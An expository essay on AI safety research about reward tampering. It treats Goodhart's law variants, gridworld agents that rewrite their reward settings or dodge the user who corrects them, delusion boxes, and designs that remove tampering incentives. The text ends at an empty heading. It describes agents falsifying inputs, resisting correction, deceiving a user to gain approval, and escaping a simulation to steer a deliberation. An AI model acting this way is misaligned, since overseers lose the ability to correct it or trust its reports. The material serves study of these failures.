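# Agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward, and whether they show that tampering is a separate kind of Goodhart failure

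## Goodhart's law, reward tampering and the argument to be tested

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. His original version, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), was that any statistical pattern people observe is likely to break down once they use it "for control purposes". AI researchers took up the law because in much of machine learning, a designer cannot write down exactly what they want (the true goal) and instead gives the system a measurable stand-in to optimize (the proxy).

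In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn it the most numerical reward, and that reward is the proxy. Goodhart's law takes a distinctive form here because an agent that acts in the real world can act on the computer that calculates its reward, the sensors that feed this computer, or the people whose judgments train it. An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to interfere with any of these if doing so raises the reward, and such interference is called reward tampering.

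Over about two decades, researchers have described agents that gain nothing by tampering, even though their reward function is as flawed as before. This is odd for a Goodhart failure, since the obvious way to fix a bad proxy is to find a better one. Tampering may be a different kind of failure from the rest, or it may be the same kind with a convenient remedy.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms and illustrated each with an example about height and basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant later defined all four as cases in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy collapse.

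- *Regressional Goodhart*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy value also selects for noise. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player in the game, who in Garrabrant's example stands 6′3″.
- *Extremal Goodhart*: extreme proxy values occur in unusual circumstances, where the ordinary relationship to the goal may no longer hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
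- *Causal Goodhart*: proxy and goal go together, but the proxy does not bring the goal about, so pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Somebody who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and starts to practise.
- *Adversarial Goodhart*: another agent, with a goal of its own, exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these and the hardest to escape. Suppose that the goal $G$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $1$ and $\sigma^2$, and that the proxy $M$ is their sum. An option with proxy value $m$ then has an expected true value of $m/(1+\sigma^2)$. If the variances are equal, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. The chooser should still take the option with the highest score, because it also has the highest expected true value.

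Extremal Goodhart can do much more damage. In Garrabrant's abstract example, goal and proxy follow a correlated bell-shaped distribution, except that only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. A moderate search for a high proxy value finds points where the goal is also high. A search through enormously many points ends at the edge of the circle, where the proxy reaches its maximum but the goal is no better than average. At that level of optimization, the correlation no longer matters because the boundary determines which point is selected.

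Both of these effects can arise when the optimizer only selects among available states. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Garrabrant's test for it is whether the effect disappears when one samples a world with a high proxy value instead of causing the proxy to be high. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a variety of causal Goodhart called metric manipulation, in which the optimizer sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores, and an agent that overwrites its own reward looks much like that teacher. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent, who can use any of the other mechanisms.

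### The reward and the machinery that produces it

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The probabilities of the next state depend only on $S_t$ and $A_t$. A reward function assigns a number $R_t$ to each state. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of these numbers.

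In this model the reward function is a piece of mathematics that sits outside the world, where nobody can get at it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, moved it inside. Their implemented reward function is a physical thing, typically a program on a nearby computer, and its settings can change while the agent is at work. Write $\Theta_t$ for the settings at step $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the settings that the designer intended. The same state then has two rewards:

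$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R_t^* = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

The observed reward $R_t$ is the number that the agent receives and maximizes. The intended reward $R_t^*$ is the one that would have encouraged the agent to do the task. The two differ whenever the settings are wrong, regardless of who or what made them wrong.

A user may change the settings to correct them, so Everitt and colleagues need to distinguish correction from abuse. They set out conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains the function. *Reward-function tampering* occurs when the agent influences the implemented reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

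Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and forges one containing a reward function that always returns the maximum. Preventing the user from making a legitimate correction to a faulty reward function is also reward tampering, because the agent has improperly influenced the function even though it hasn't changed anything.

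In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies the observations the function receives about the world. A reward function normally relies on some relationship between these observations and the facts that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and the camera shows something else. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug that makes its GPS receiver report arrival at the destination, and then stop driving. The extreme case is the "delusion box", an enclosure in which the agent controls every observation its reward function receives.

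In *gaming*, unlike both of these, the agent leaves the machinery intact and finds states that a flawed reward function values too highly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent given a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In both cases the reward program ran as written and received accurate information about the world.

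Researchers use these terms differently. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, treat gaming and tampering as two kinds of "reward hacking". Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for both and count tampering as one challenge within it. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues is itself inconsistent, since it excludes gaming from reward tampering at the start but later describes input tampering as a kind of gaming that works by giving the reward function false input. That description is reasonable, because a reward function that gives reward for a picture of a diamond does evaluate the situation incorrectly. But the cases still differ in where the agent has its influence, because the Lego arm changed the position of a block, while the car with the faulty GPS changed the information available to its reward function.

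Some cases are still hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought it had grasped the object. The camera worked normally, which suggests gaming. But the hand broke the usual link between grasping an object and appearing to grasp it, which suggests input tampering. The answer depends largely on the range of variation the designer had in mind, if the designer had thought about it at all.

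The definition of reward-function tampering has a similar dependence. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify such tampering in an ordinary Markov decision process, where a program that computes rewards is just part of the environment. The designer has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which influences on it are improper. Any claim that tampering has a structure of its own therefore calls for some caution, since part of that structure comes from the designer's description.

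### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test their designs on a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. The agent walks from cell to cell and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The intended task is to gather diamonds in one region of the grid, the goal area.

Two parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, make up the settings of the implemented reward function. Each is either $-1$ or $+1$, and the observed reward at step $t$ is

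$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The intended reward parameters are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. The episode begins with these values reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. Each parameter has its own tile and flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands on that tile. A third tile is the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values whenever the agent visits. The user relies on the agent not walking around the user and not stepping on the parameter tiles.

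The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. Given room for all three in the goal area, the formula yields these rewards for each step after the agent has finished pushing:

| Settings (diamond, rock) | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1: the initial error stays | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1, −1: the user has corrected it | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1, +1: the agent has flipped the diamond parameter | the diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |

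The intended behaviour earns 1 per step. A standard agent, one that maximizes the sum of its observed rewards, can earn 3 per step by going around the user, stepping once on the diamond tile and pushing everything it can find into the goal area. The extra walking and pushing take a limited number of steps, while the extra reward arrives at every later step, so tampering earns more in total in any episode that is long enough. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and collects both rocks and diamonds.

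The agent's reasoning here is sound. It has solved the problem its designer posed, and better planning would only make it do so faster. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter saw the same thing when they trained agents in a related gridworld, where the agent can push around the words that define the reward. A standard agent soon discovered that tampering increased its reward. It received more observed reward than an agent that did not tamper, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

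The example contains two separate problems: the reward function starts out wrong, and the agent can change it. Starting with the right settings would fix the first problem but not the second, because the agent would get a reward of 3 by changing the settings to $+1$ for everything and only 1 by leaving them alone.

### What a diagram can rule out

A gridworld shows how one agent behaves in one environment. To assess a design in general, Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes (the utility nodes), and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the first variable may causally affect the second. An arrow from a variable into a square means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

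An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. If the agent can influence a variable $X$, a directed path of arrows leads from a decision to $X$. If $X$ can influence the reward, a directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node. So if no directed path runs from a decision through $X$ to a utility node, influencing $X$ cannot be an instrumental goal.

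For the standard agent in the gridworld, the diagram contains the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, in which the first action moves objects and the new state produces reward. The designer wants the agent to earn reward this way. The diagram also contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, in which the action changes the settings and the settings produce the reward. Both paths end at the same node, and the agent will use whatever mixture yields the most reward.

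The converse does not hold, because an arrow means only that one variable *can* depend on another, and there may be no actual dependence. If a reward function already gave the maximum in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it, though the diagram would have the same arrows. For this reason Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. In the gridworld, the incentive exists because 3 is greater than 1, which the diagram alone could not have established.

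This one-sidedness suits designers, who mostly want to prove that an incentive is absent. If the diagram is right, such a proof holds however capable the agent becomes, because even a better planner cannot use a path that does not exist. But each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and a capable agent may find one that the designer forgot to draw.

### The argument from removability

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to prevent tampering indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most such defences. They instead change the agent's objective so that changing the reward settings no longer affects anything the agent maximizes. This leaves the reward function as exposed to tampering as before, and no more accurate.

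One can use remedies of this sort to build an argument about what tampering is. The parts of this argument come from several works, none of which states it in full.

1. Some change in how an agent evaluates possible futures removes its incentive to tamper, without improving the reward function.
2. No comparable change removes the other Goodhart effects.
3. A failure that a designer can remove separately in this way has a separate structure.

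If all three hold, reward tampering is structurally different from the other ways in which optimizing a proxy fails.

The first premise has the most direct support. Everitt and colleagues find at least one design principle against each form of tampering, though they say these principles leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, offer a method for cases where the agent can influence all the feedback it learns from. Their training procedure asks for feedback on an action sampled independently of the one the agent takes. This changes how training collects feedback more than how an agent evaluates futures, so it fits the premise loosely. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain arrows are missing, and Uesato and colleagues prove their result for what they call a natural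 class of corruption functions. The premise also concerns only incentives, so an agent without a reason to tamper might still damage its reward function by accident.

The second premise is a universal negative, so a single counterexample would refute it. In its favour, Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Krakovna and Kumar (2019) also observe, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, that remedies for badly designed proxies make the agent take the proxy less literally, whereas remedies for tampering alter the causal graph. Whether the premise holds depends largely on what "comparable" means. The fair reading seems to be that a comparable change leaves the reward function as it is, alters only how the agent evaluates futures, and removes the incentive entirely. If reducing the problem were enough, the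 premise would be hard to defend, because an agent that optimizes less hard also suffers less from extremal Goodhart. If only a cut in the causal graph counted, the premise would be nearly true by definition.

The argument relies on its third premise, the philosophical one, to get from a difference in cures to a difference in kind. Garrabrant's practice gives this premise some support. He distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other mechanisms because it goes away under sampling, and extremal from regressional Goodhart because only the extremal effect goes away in a simple multivariate normal distribution. But these tests separate mechanisms within Goodhart's law, and "separate structure" could mean only a separate mechanism of that sort. Krakovna and Kumar come closest to making the whole argument, since they distinguish the cures for tampering from the cures for bad proxies, but they still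 classify tampering as causal Goodhart.

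## Evaluating futures with the present reward function

A standard planning agent scores each future it considers by the reward it expects to receive there, so if the reward function is rewritten in that future, the rewritten version determines the score. The agent could instead score the states it expects with its current reward function and ignore any later version. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. It is the most direct support for the argument from removability, because it changes only which version of the reward function scores the future.

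### How the agent chooses

At step $k$, a current-reward-function agent does three things:

1. For each plan it could follow, it predicts the states $S_{k+1},\ldots,S_m$ that the plan would produce, where $m$ is the last step of the episode.
2. It scores every one of those states with $\Theta_k$, the settings its reward function has at step $k$, and adds up the scores.
3. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total.

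At the next step it starts again, using whatever settings the reward function has by then. The objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. In the sum on the left, the agent scores the state at step $t$ with the settings that will exist at step $t$. Its actions can change those settings, so it can raise the total without improving any state. In the sum on the right, it scores every future state with the current settings, $\Theta_k$, which are already fixed when it chooses $A_k$. It can therefore raise the total only by bringing about different states.

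In the causal influence diagram, the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ loses its second arrow. The action can still change $\Theta_2$ as easily as before, but $\Theta_2$ no longer affects anything the agent maximizes at step 1. The arrow into $R_2$ now comes from $\Theta_1$, and no path leads from $A_1$ to $\Theta_1$. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out that the agent would still benefit if its current reward function gave higher rewards. The agent cannot bring this about, because the current function came before the action.

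This works only if the reward function is what Everitt and colleagues call state-based, meaning the reward for step $t$ depends on the state at step $t$ and not on the reward settings at that step. If the reward function gave points for having generous settings later, the agent would try to change its settings even when scoring every future with the present version.

The settings also affect the reward indirectly. If the agent changes $\Theta_2$, it changes what it will do at step 2, and those actions affect later states, which $\Theta_1$ scores. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its present reward function, even when a user wants to correct it.

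### The same plans, scored in two ways

In the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks, the parameters start at $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds. The agent can leave them alone, flip the diamond parameter, or visit the user, who corrects both. The scores below are per step, after the agent has finished pushing.

| Plan | Score with the settings at that time | Score with the initial settings |
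|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone, collect both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond parameter, collect everything | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Visit the user, collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent chooses by the values in the middle column, so it tampers. A current-reward-function agent chooses by the values in the right-hand column, where tampering and then collecting everything is worth less than collecting only the rocks. This is because the present settings subtract a point for collecting the diamond, regardless of the agent's future settings.

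The comparison also holds over a whole episode. Suppose $N$ steps remain once the agent has both rocks in place, and tampering and fetching the diamond would take $d$ extra steps. If we ignore what either plan earns before it is complete, the standard agent compares $3(N-d)$ with $2N$ and tampers whenever $N > 3d$. The current-reward-function agent compares $N-d$ with $2N$, and $2N$ is larger however long the episode lasts. It could also flip the parameter and then collect only the rocks, but this would only delay the same reward of 2 per step.

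In the experiment with movable words by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, the agent that did not tamper was a current-reward-function agent, and the initial reward function correctly rewarded diamonds. The gridworld in the table starts with a reward function that rewards rocks, and the present settings rank the rocks-only plan highest. An agent that follows this plan earns an intended reward of $-2$ per step. The standard agent, after tampering, also brings in the diamond and earns an intended reward of $-1$. Removing the incentive to tamper therefore makes the result worse here by the designer's measure.

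This happens because the initial settings are exactly backwards, so when the standard agent flips the diamond parameter, it happens to move it to the intended value. If the settings were right from the start, an agent that tampered would flip the rock parameter and collect everything. Under the present settings, that would score $1 - 2 = -1$, against $1$ for the diamond alone, so the current-reward-function agent would do the intended task. Scoring futures with the present function protects whatever function the agent has. The new objective depends on $\Theta_k$ and not on the intended settings $\Theta_*$, so it cannot correct an error in $\Theta_k$.

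### From Gödel machines to DeepMind

The idea is older than the name. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goal. It carries out a rewrite only after it has proved a theorem of the form

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is and keep searching}),$$

where $u$ is the program's utility function, the formula that says how good a situation is. The same $u$, the present one, appears on both sides. The machine can therefore adopt a new utility function only if it can prove that doing so is better according to the old one. This also covers the rewrites that a new version of the code might make later, since their consequences are among the things that $u$ evaluates. Everitt and colleagues, who cite a 2007 version of the work, think that Schmidhuber may have been the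 first to come across the problem of reward-function tampering.

His solution does less than this credit may suggest, because of what he typically puts into the formula. Schmidhuber's usual example of a utility function is

$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau} r(\tau)\Big],$$

the expected sum of the reward inputs that the machine will receive during the rest of its life. A machine with this utility function would refuse to replace it with an easier one. It would still have a reason to take over whatever sends the reward inputs, because incoming reward is exactly what the formula counts. Schmidhuber himself mentions environments in which the machine does best by activating its pleasure centre over and over, and may delete most of its own software to do this faster. So it isn't enough for an agent to evaluate the future with its present formula. The formula also has to be about states of the world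 and not about a reward signal that the agent expects to receive.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) centres on this second point. Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that human goals are different. His alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, applies a utility function directly to the futures it predicts, so reward has no special status among possible events. The agent can also be unsure which utility function is right and learn from evidence, so the designer does not need to know the goal completely in advance.

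In the same year, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can modify themselves. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they gave four kinds of agents access to a delusion box, which let the agents falsify their own observations. The box undermined the utility functions of the reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected. A goal-seeking agent does not depend on a reward signal, but if it judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, it can still gain by falsifying them. Keeping the utility function fixed does not stop an agent from falsifying its input, so input tampering needs a different remedy.

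Later work made the conditions more exact. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and three co-authors, 2016) concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its consequences and evaluates the future with its current utility function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as a diagram. The agents it describes simulate the states each policy would probably lead to and evaluate these with "the current or initial reward function". The paper credits Schmidhuber, Orseau and Ring, and Bill Hibbard, among others. Hibbard's agents apply a utility function to their model of the world.

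Whether an agent uses the current or the initial reward function matters only once somebody changes the settings. An agent that always used $\Theta_1$ would keep collecting rocks after the user corrected its reward function. An agent that uses $\Theta_k$ adopts the correction at the next step, but it would also adopt a harmful accidental change.

### A model and a function to query

A current-reward-function agent needs to predict states separately from rewards. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms don't, because they learn from the stream of reward numbers that follows their actions. That stream doesn't show whether a high number came from a diamond or from a change in the settings. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain that if an agent that learns this way has a model that can predict the effect of tampering, it can learn that tampering leads to higher numbers and adapt its behaviour.

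The agent also needs query access to the reward function, meaning it can find out what the function would return for a state that has not occurred. In the gridworld, the designer can provide this by telling the agent how to read the reward settings off the grid. The agent then considers a future state with the diamond in the goal area and scores that state using the settings it sees now, without receiving any reward.

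Everitt, Kumar and Hutter believe that most model-based algorithms, which plan with a learned or given model of the world, could be converted relatively easily to evaluate futures with the present reward function. They expect more trouble with model-free algorithms, which learn the value of situations or actions without simulating what comes next, but their own experiment used a model-free version. They trained one value function to estimate the number of rocks in the goal area and another to estimate the number of diamonds. The current reward words determined which one the agent maximized, so an agent that accidentally pushed the reward word could switch from maximizing diamonds to maximizing rocks.

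This shortcut works because the gridworld has only two things to count, and the reward function is a simple choice between them. A reward function with millions of learned parameters can't be reduced to a choice between a few quantities, and it has far too many possible settings to train a separate value function for each. The experiment therefore shows that the changed objective can remove tampering from a trained agent's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how to implement that objective at scale.

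Query access is even harder to arrange when the reward comes from a person. A planner may need to evaluate thousands of imagined futures for every action, which is more than anyone can judge, so the designer has to replace the person with a model of their judgment.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

An older word for an agent's interference with its own reward is "wireheading". It alludes to a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode, and kept pressing until they forgot to eat and sleep. In a pair of posts, the second being *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, distinguished two problems that go by this name.

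Demski's *easy problem of wireheading* is that an agent has an incentive to hack a reward-giving system if it predicts the system's output and acts to make that output high. Dewey's observation-utility agent avoids this by using the same system to evaluate its plans, without predicting what the system will output later. Demski compares the change to the difference between using an expression and mentioning it. The standard agent maximizes "the function in the utility module", whichever function that turns out to be, so it can succeed by replacing the function. The observation-utility agent maximizes the particular function that is in the module now.

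A designer could instead try to punish every attempt at interference. Demski objects that nobody knows in advance everything that would need punishing, and that the agent keeps getting smarter while its reward circuit stays the same. Changing how the agent evaluates its plans removes the need to list every punishable act, at least for this kind of interference.

The *hard problem* arises when the designer cannot write down a function to put in the module. If the aim is to do what a particular human wants, the designer has to define how much the human likes a plan, and Demski warns that the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. For example, the function might return 1 if the user reports being satisfied at the end of the day and 0 otherwise. If honest work leads to a satisfied report with probability 0.8 and skilful deception does so with probability 0.99, the present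 function scores deception higher. An agent that leaves the function untouched and evaluates every future with today's version will therefore still choose to deceive.

Demski also describes how the easy problem can turn into the hard one when a utility function is too difficult for the agent to compute, so the agent has to reason about what the function would return. In his example, an AI's goal is to do whatever an idealized human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI works out that the society would build a simulation containing a copy of the AI, and that the copy could break out and control the deliberation. The AI's decisions now affect what its utility function returns, even though nobody has altered the function. Query access is therefore a substantial requirement, because an agent that can only guess at the answers may be able to influence them.

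One response to the hard problem is the approval-directed agent, which maximizes a human's approval of each action and does not plan to maximize approval overall. According to Demski, this deals with the incentive to manipulate the human, but the designer then has to trust a learned model of how the human evaluates actions, and the agent has to compete with systems that benefit from planning ahead.

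When the DeepMind account appeared in August 2019, Steven Byrnes commented in an online forum that, unless he was missing something, current-reward-function optimization was the solution to Demski's easy problem. He praised the researchers for working out how to put the principle into practice, but implied that the principle was already known. His comment left the hard problem open. Tom Everitt agreed that there was a simple correspondence. He equated the easy problem with reward-function tampering, the hard problem with tampering with the feedback that trains the function, and his own design with Demski's observation-utility agent. He added that input tampering did not fit Demski's distinction.

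Everitt's correspondence needs some adjustment because a later paper by Everitt and colleagues (2021) counts feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering. The change of objective does help with some feedback tampering. If feedback affects only future versions of the reward function, an agent that scores the future with the present version gains nothing directly from corrupting that feedback. But if the present function already rewards the user's approval, or if corrupted feedback has already shaped it, the agent will pursue the wrong thing. The first premise of the argument from removability is therefore secure for an agent's interference with the function itself, but much less so for its influence on the people whose judgments the function is supposed to represent.

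## Agents that ignore how a changed reward function would change their later actions

A current-reward-function agent scores future outcomes with its current reward settings, so its aim changes whenever those settings do. In the gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, meet the user, and then take the rocks out to make room for a diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour *time-inconsistent* because the plan that was best at one step is no longer best at a later one, even though the rocks and diamonds are the same.

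A planning agent therefore has to assume something about its later actions. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that it will choose each later action with whatever settings it has by then. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would choose every later action with its present settings. Both agents score the predicted states with the same function, $\Theta_k$, but they predict different states.

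### Why an agent would protect a bad reward function

The TI-considering agent plans backwards. It starts with the last action of the episode and works out what an agent would do in every possible state, under every possible setting of the reward function. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the present. It can then predict how each possible later self would behave, and it uses its present reward function to score the results.

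In the gridworld, the initial settings reward rocks. If the agent visits the user, it will later collect the diamond, which earns less reward under the initial settings than collecting the rocks. An optimal TI-considering agent therefore avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and collects rocks. In the causal influence diagram, this incentive follows the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where $\Theta_1$ determines $R_3$.

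Stephen Omohundro had made the general argument in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, because the agent is more likely to achieve it if its future self still pursues it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Clark adds that an agent with a settled goal can weaken human control without harming anybody, for example by making itself indispensable. Walking around the user is a very mild form of such resistance. Clark's argument does not cover agents that are unsure of their goal, which may do better by deferring to people.

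The incentive that leads a TI-considering agent to protect a mistaken reward function is useful when the function is correct, because the agent then protects it from accidental changes. If the gridworld started with the intended settings, the agent would avoid the rock tile, because stepping on it would lead its later self to collect rocks as well.

### An agent with no stake in its later settings

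For each policy, the TI-ignoring agent predicts the states that would follow if it kept to that policy until the end, and scores them with its current settings, $\Theta_k$. It then takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step, it does the same with whatever settings it has then, $\Theta_{k+1}$. The agent doesn't need to predict its future settings, and its calculation leaves out how its action affects them, so it has no reason to protect or change them.

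An agent can ignore how its later actions would change without holding a false belief. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter noted in their 2016 paper on self-modification that an agent could accurately model how its actions change it and still optimize an objective that leaves those changes out. Learning more about itself would not necessarily make such an agent TI-considering.

Everitt and colleagues report that an optimal TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, and gathers diamonds as intended. It starts with a function that rewards rocks, however, and nothing in its objective tells it to look for the user. The explanation is in the layout:

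| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Agent | Wall | Goal area | Goal area |
| | User | | | |
| | | Diamond | Rock | |
| Rock setting | | | | Rock |
| Diamond setting | | | | |

To push a rock up into the goal area, the agent has to get below it. The wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent's first step must be either left or down onto the user's tile. Going left and around the user takes two extra steps, which delays the reward, so the agent walks over the user on its way to the rocks. The user corrects the settings, and at the next step the agent makes a new plan and heads for the diamond.

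If the user stood in the top left corner instead, the agent would go straight down, fetch the rocks and never receive the correction. Its intended reward would be $-2$ per step, the same as the TI-considering agent's. The agent also stays off the parameter tiles only because of the layout. If one lay on the shortest route to the rocks, the agent would step on it, because a detour would take longer and the agent doesn't count a changed setting as a loss. The design ensures only that the agent won't go out of its way to meet the user, avoid the user or alter its settings.

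### The three assumptions

These results depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails when others can read it. For example, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them.
- The reward function is *uninformative* if the settings add nothing to what the state and action already tell the agent about the next state: $P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t,\Theta_1,\ldots,\Theta_t)=P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)$. This fails when the user's reaction to a changed setting would reveal something useful, since the agent could then change the setting to see what the user does.
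- The reward function is *state-based*, as before: it scores states and not settings. This could fail if a designer tried to deter tampering by deducting 5 points for every step on which the settings differ from the original ones.

The penalty in this last example would backfire in the gridworld. The agent would have to take its future settings into account, because the present function refers to them. It would expect $2-5=-3$ per step if it crossed the user's tile and still collected both rocks, but 2 if it took the two-step detour. Even a TI-ignoring agent would then avoid the user, which is the kind of tampering the penalty was meant to prevent.

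Under all three assumptions, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function, even if we assume only that the function is private and state-based. The third assumption, that the function is uninformative, is unnecessary because the agent plans as if it would never observe the function's later settings, so it cannot plan to learn from them.

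Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will not fully hold in many settings. They think designers would easily miss these assumptions without a causal model.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) model an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it adopt any utility function. They judge the agent by its original utility function, which they assume captures what the designer wants.

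Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
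| Hedonistic | the future one | either | encourages it | an agent that cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | the current one | the current one | none | damage to itself |
| Realistic | the current one | the future one | discourages it | resistance to correction |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later utility, a function that always returns 1 yields

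$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ the total is 10, and no plan can do better. After the change, the agent has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, its only incentive is to keep running so that it keeps receiving reward.

The realistic agent foresees that if it changed its utility function in this way, its later self would be satisfied with any move and would play badly. Its current function gives lost games a low score, so the agent doesn't make the change. The 2016 paper proves that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

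The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well whichever utility function it installs, so it assigns the same value to a good move and to that move combined with a command to change the function. Everitt and his co-authors proved that, under certain independence conditions, any two policies that differ only in a self-modification have equal value for an ignorant agent. An optimal ignorant agent therefore has no reason to avoid ruining its own utility function, and may do so.

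Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify the agent. According to the 2016 paper, however, this is also true of ignorant agents, which have other optimal policies that do modify the agent. The paper's own theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

The realistic agent corresponds to the TI-considering agent, and the ignorant agent to the TI-ignoring one. The 2016 paper favours the realistic agent, but in the 2021 gridworld only the TI-ignoring agent does the intended task. The results differ because the 2016 paper starts with a correct reward function and the gridworld starts with a wrong one. Any change to a correct function is a loss, so an agent that doesn't care about changes is dangerous. But an agent that prevents changes will also preserve a wrong function.

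Everitt and his co-authors recognized this drawback in 2016. They expected realistic agents to resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent meant to learn its goal by updating that function would also have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It might even stop exploring, since exploring usually means taking actions that look worse in order to find out more.

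### Stopping an agent without teaching it a lesson

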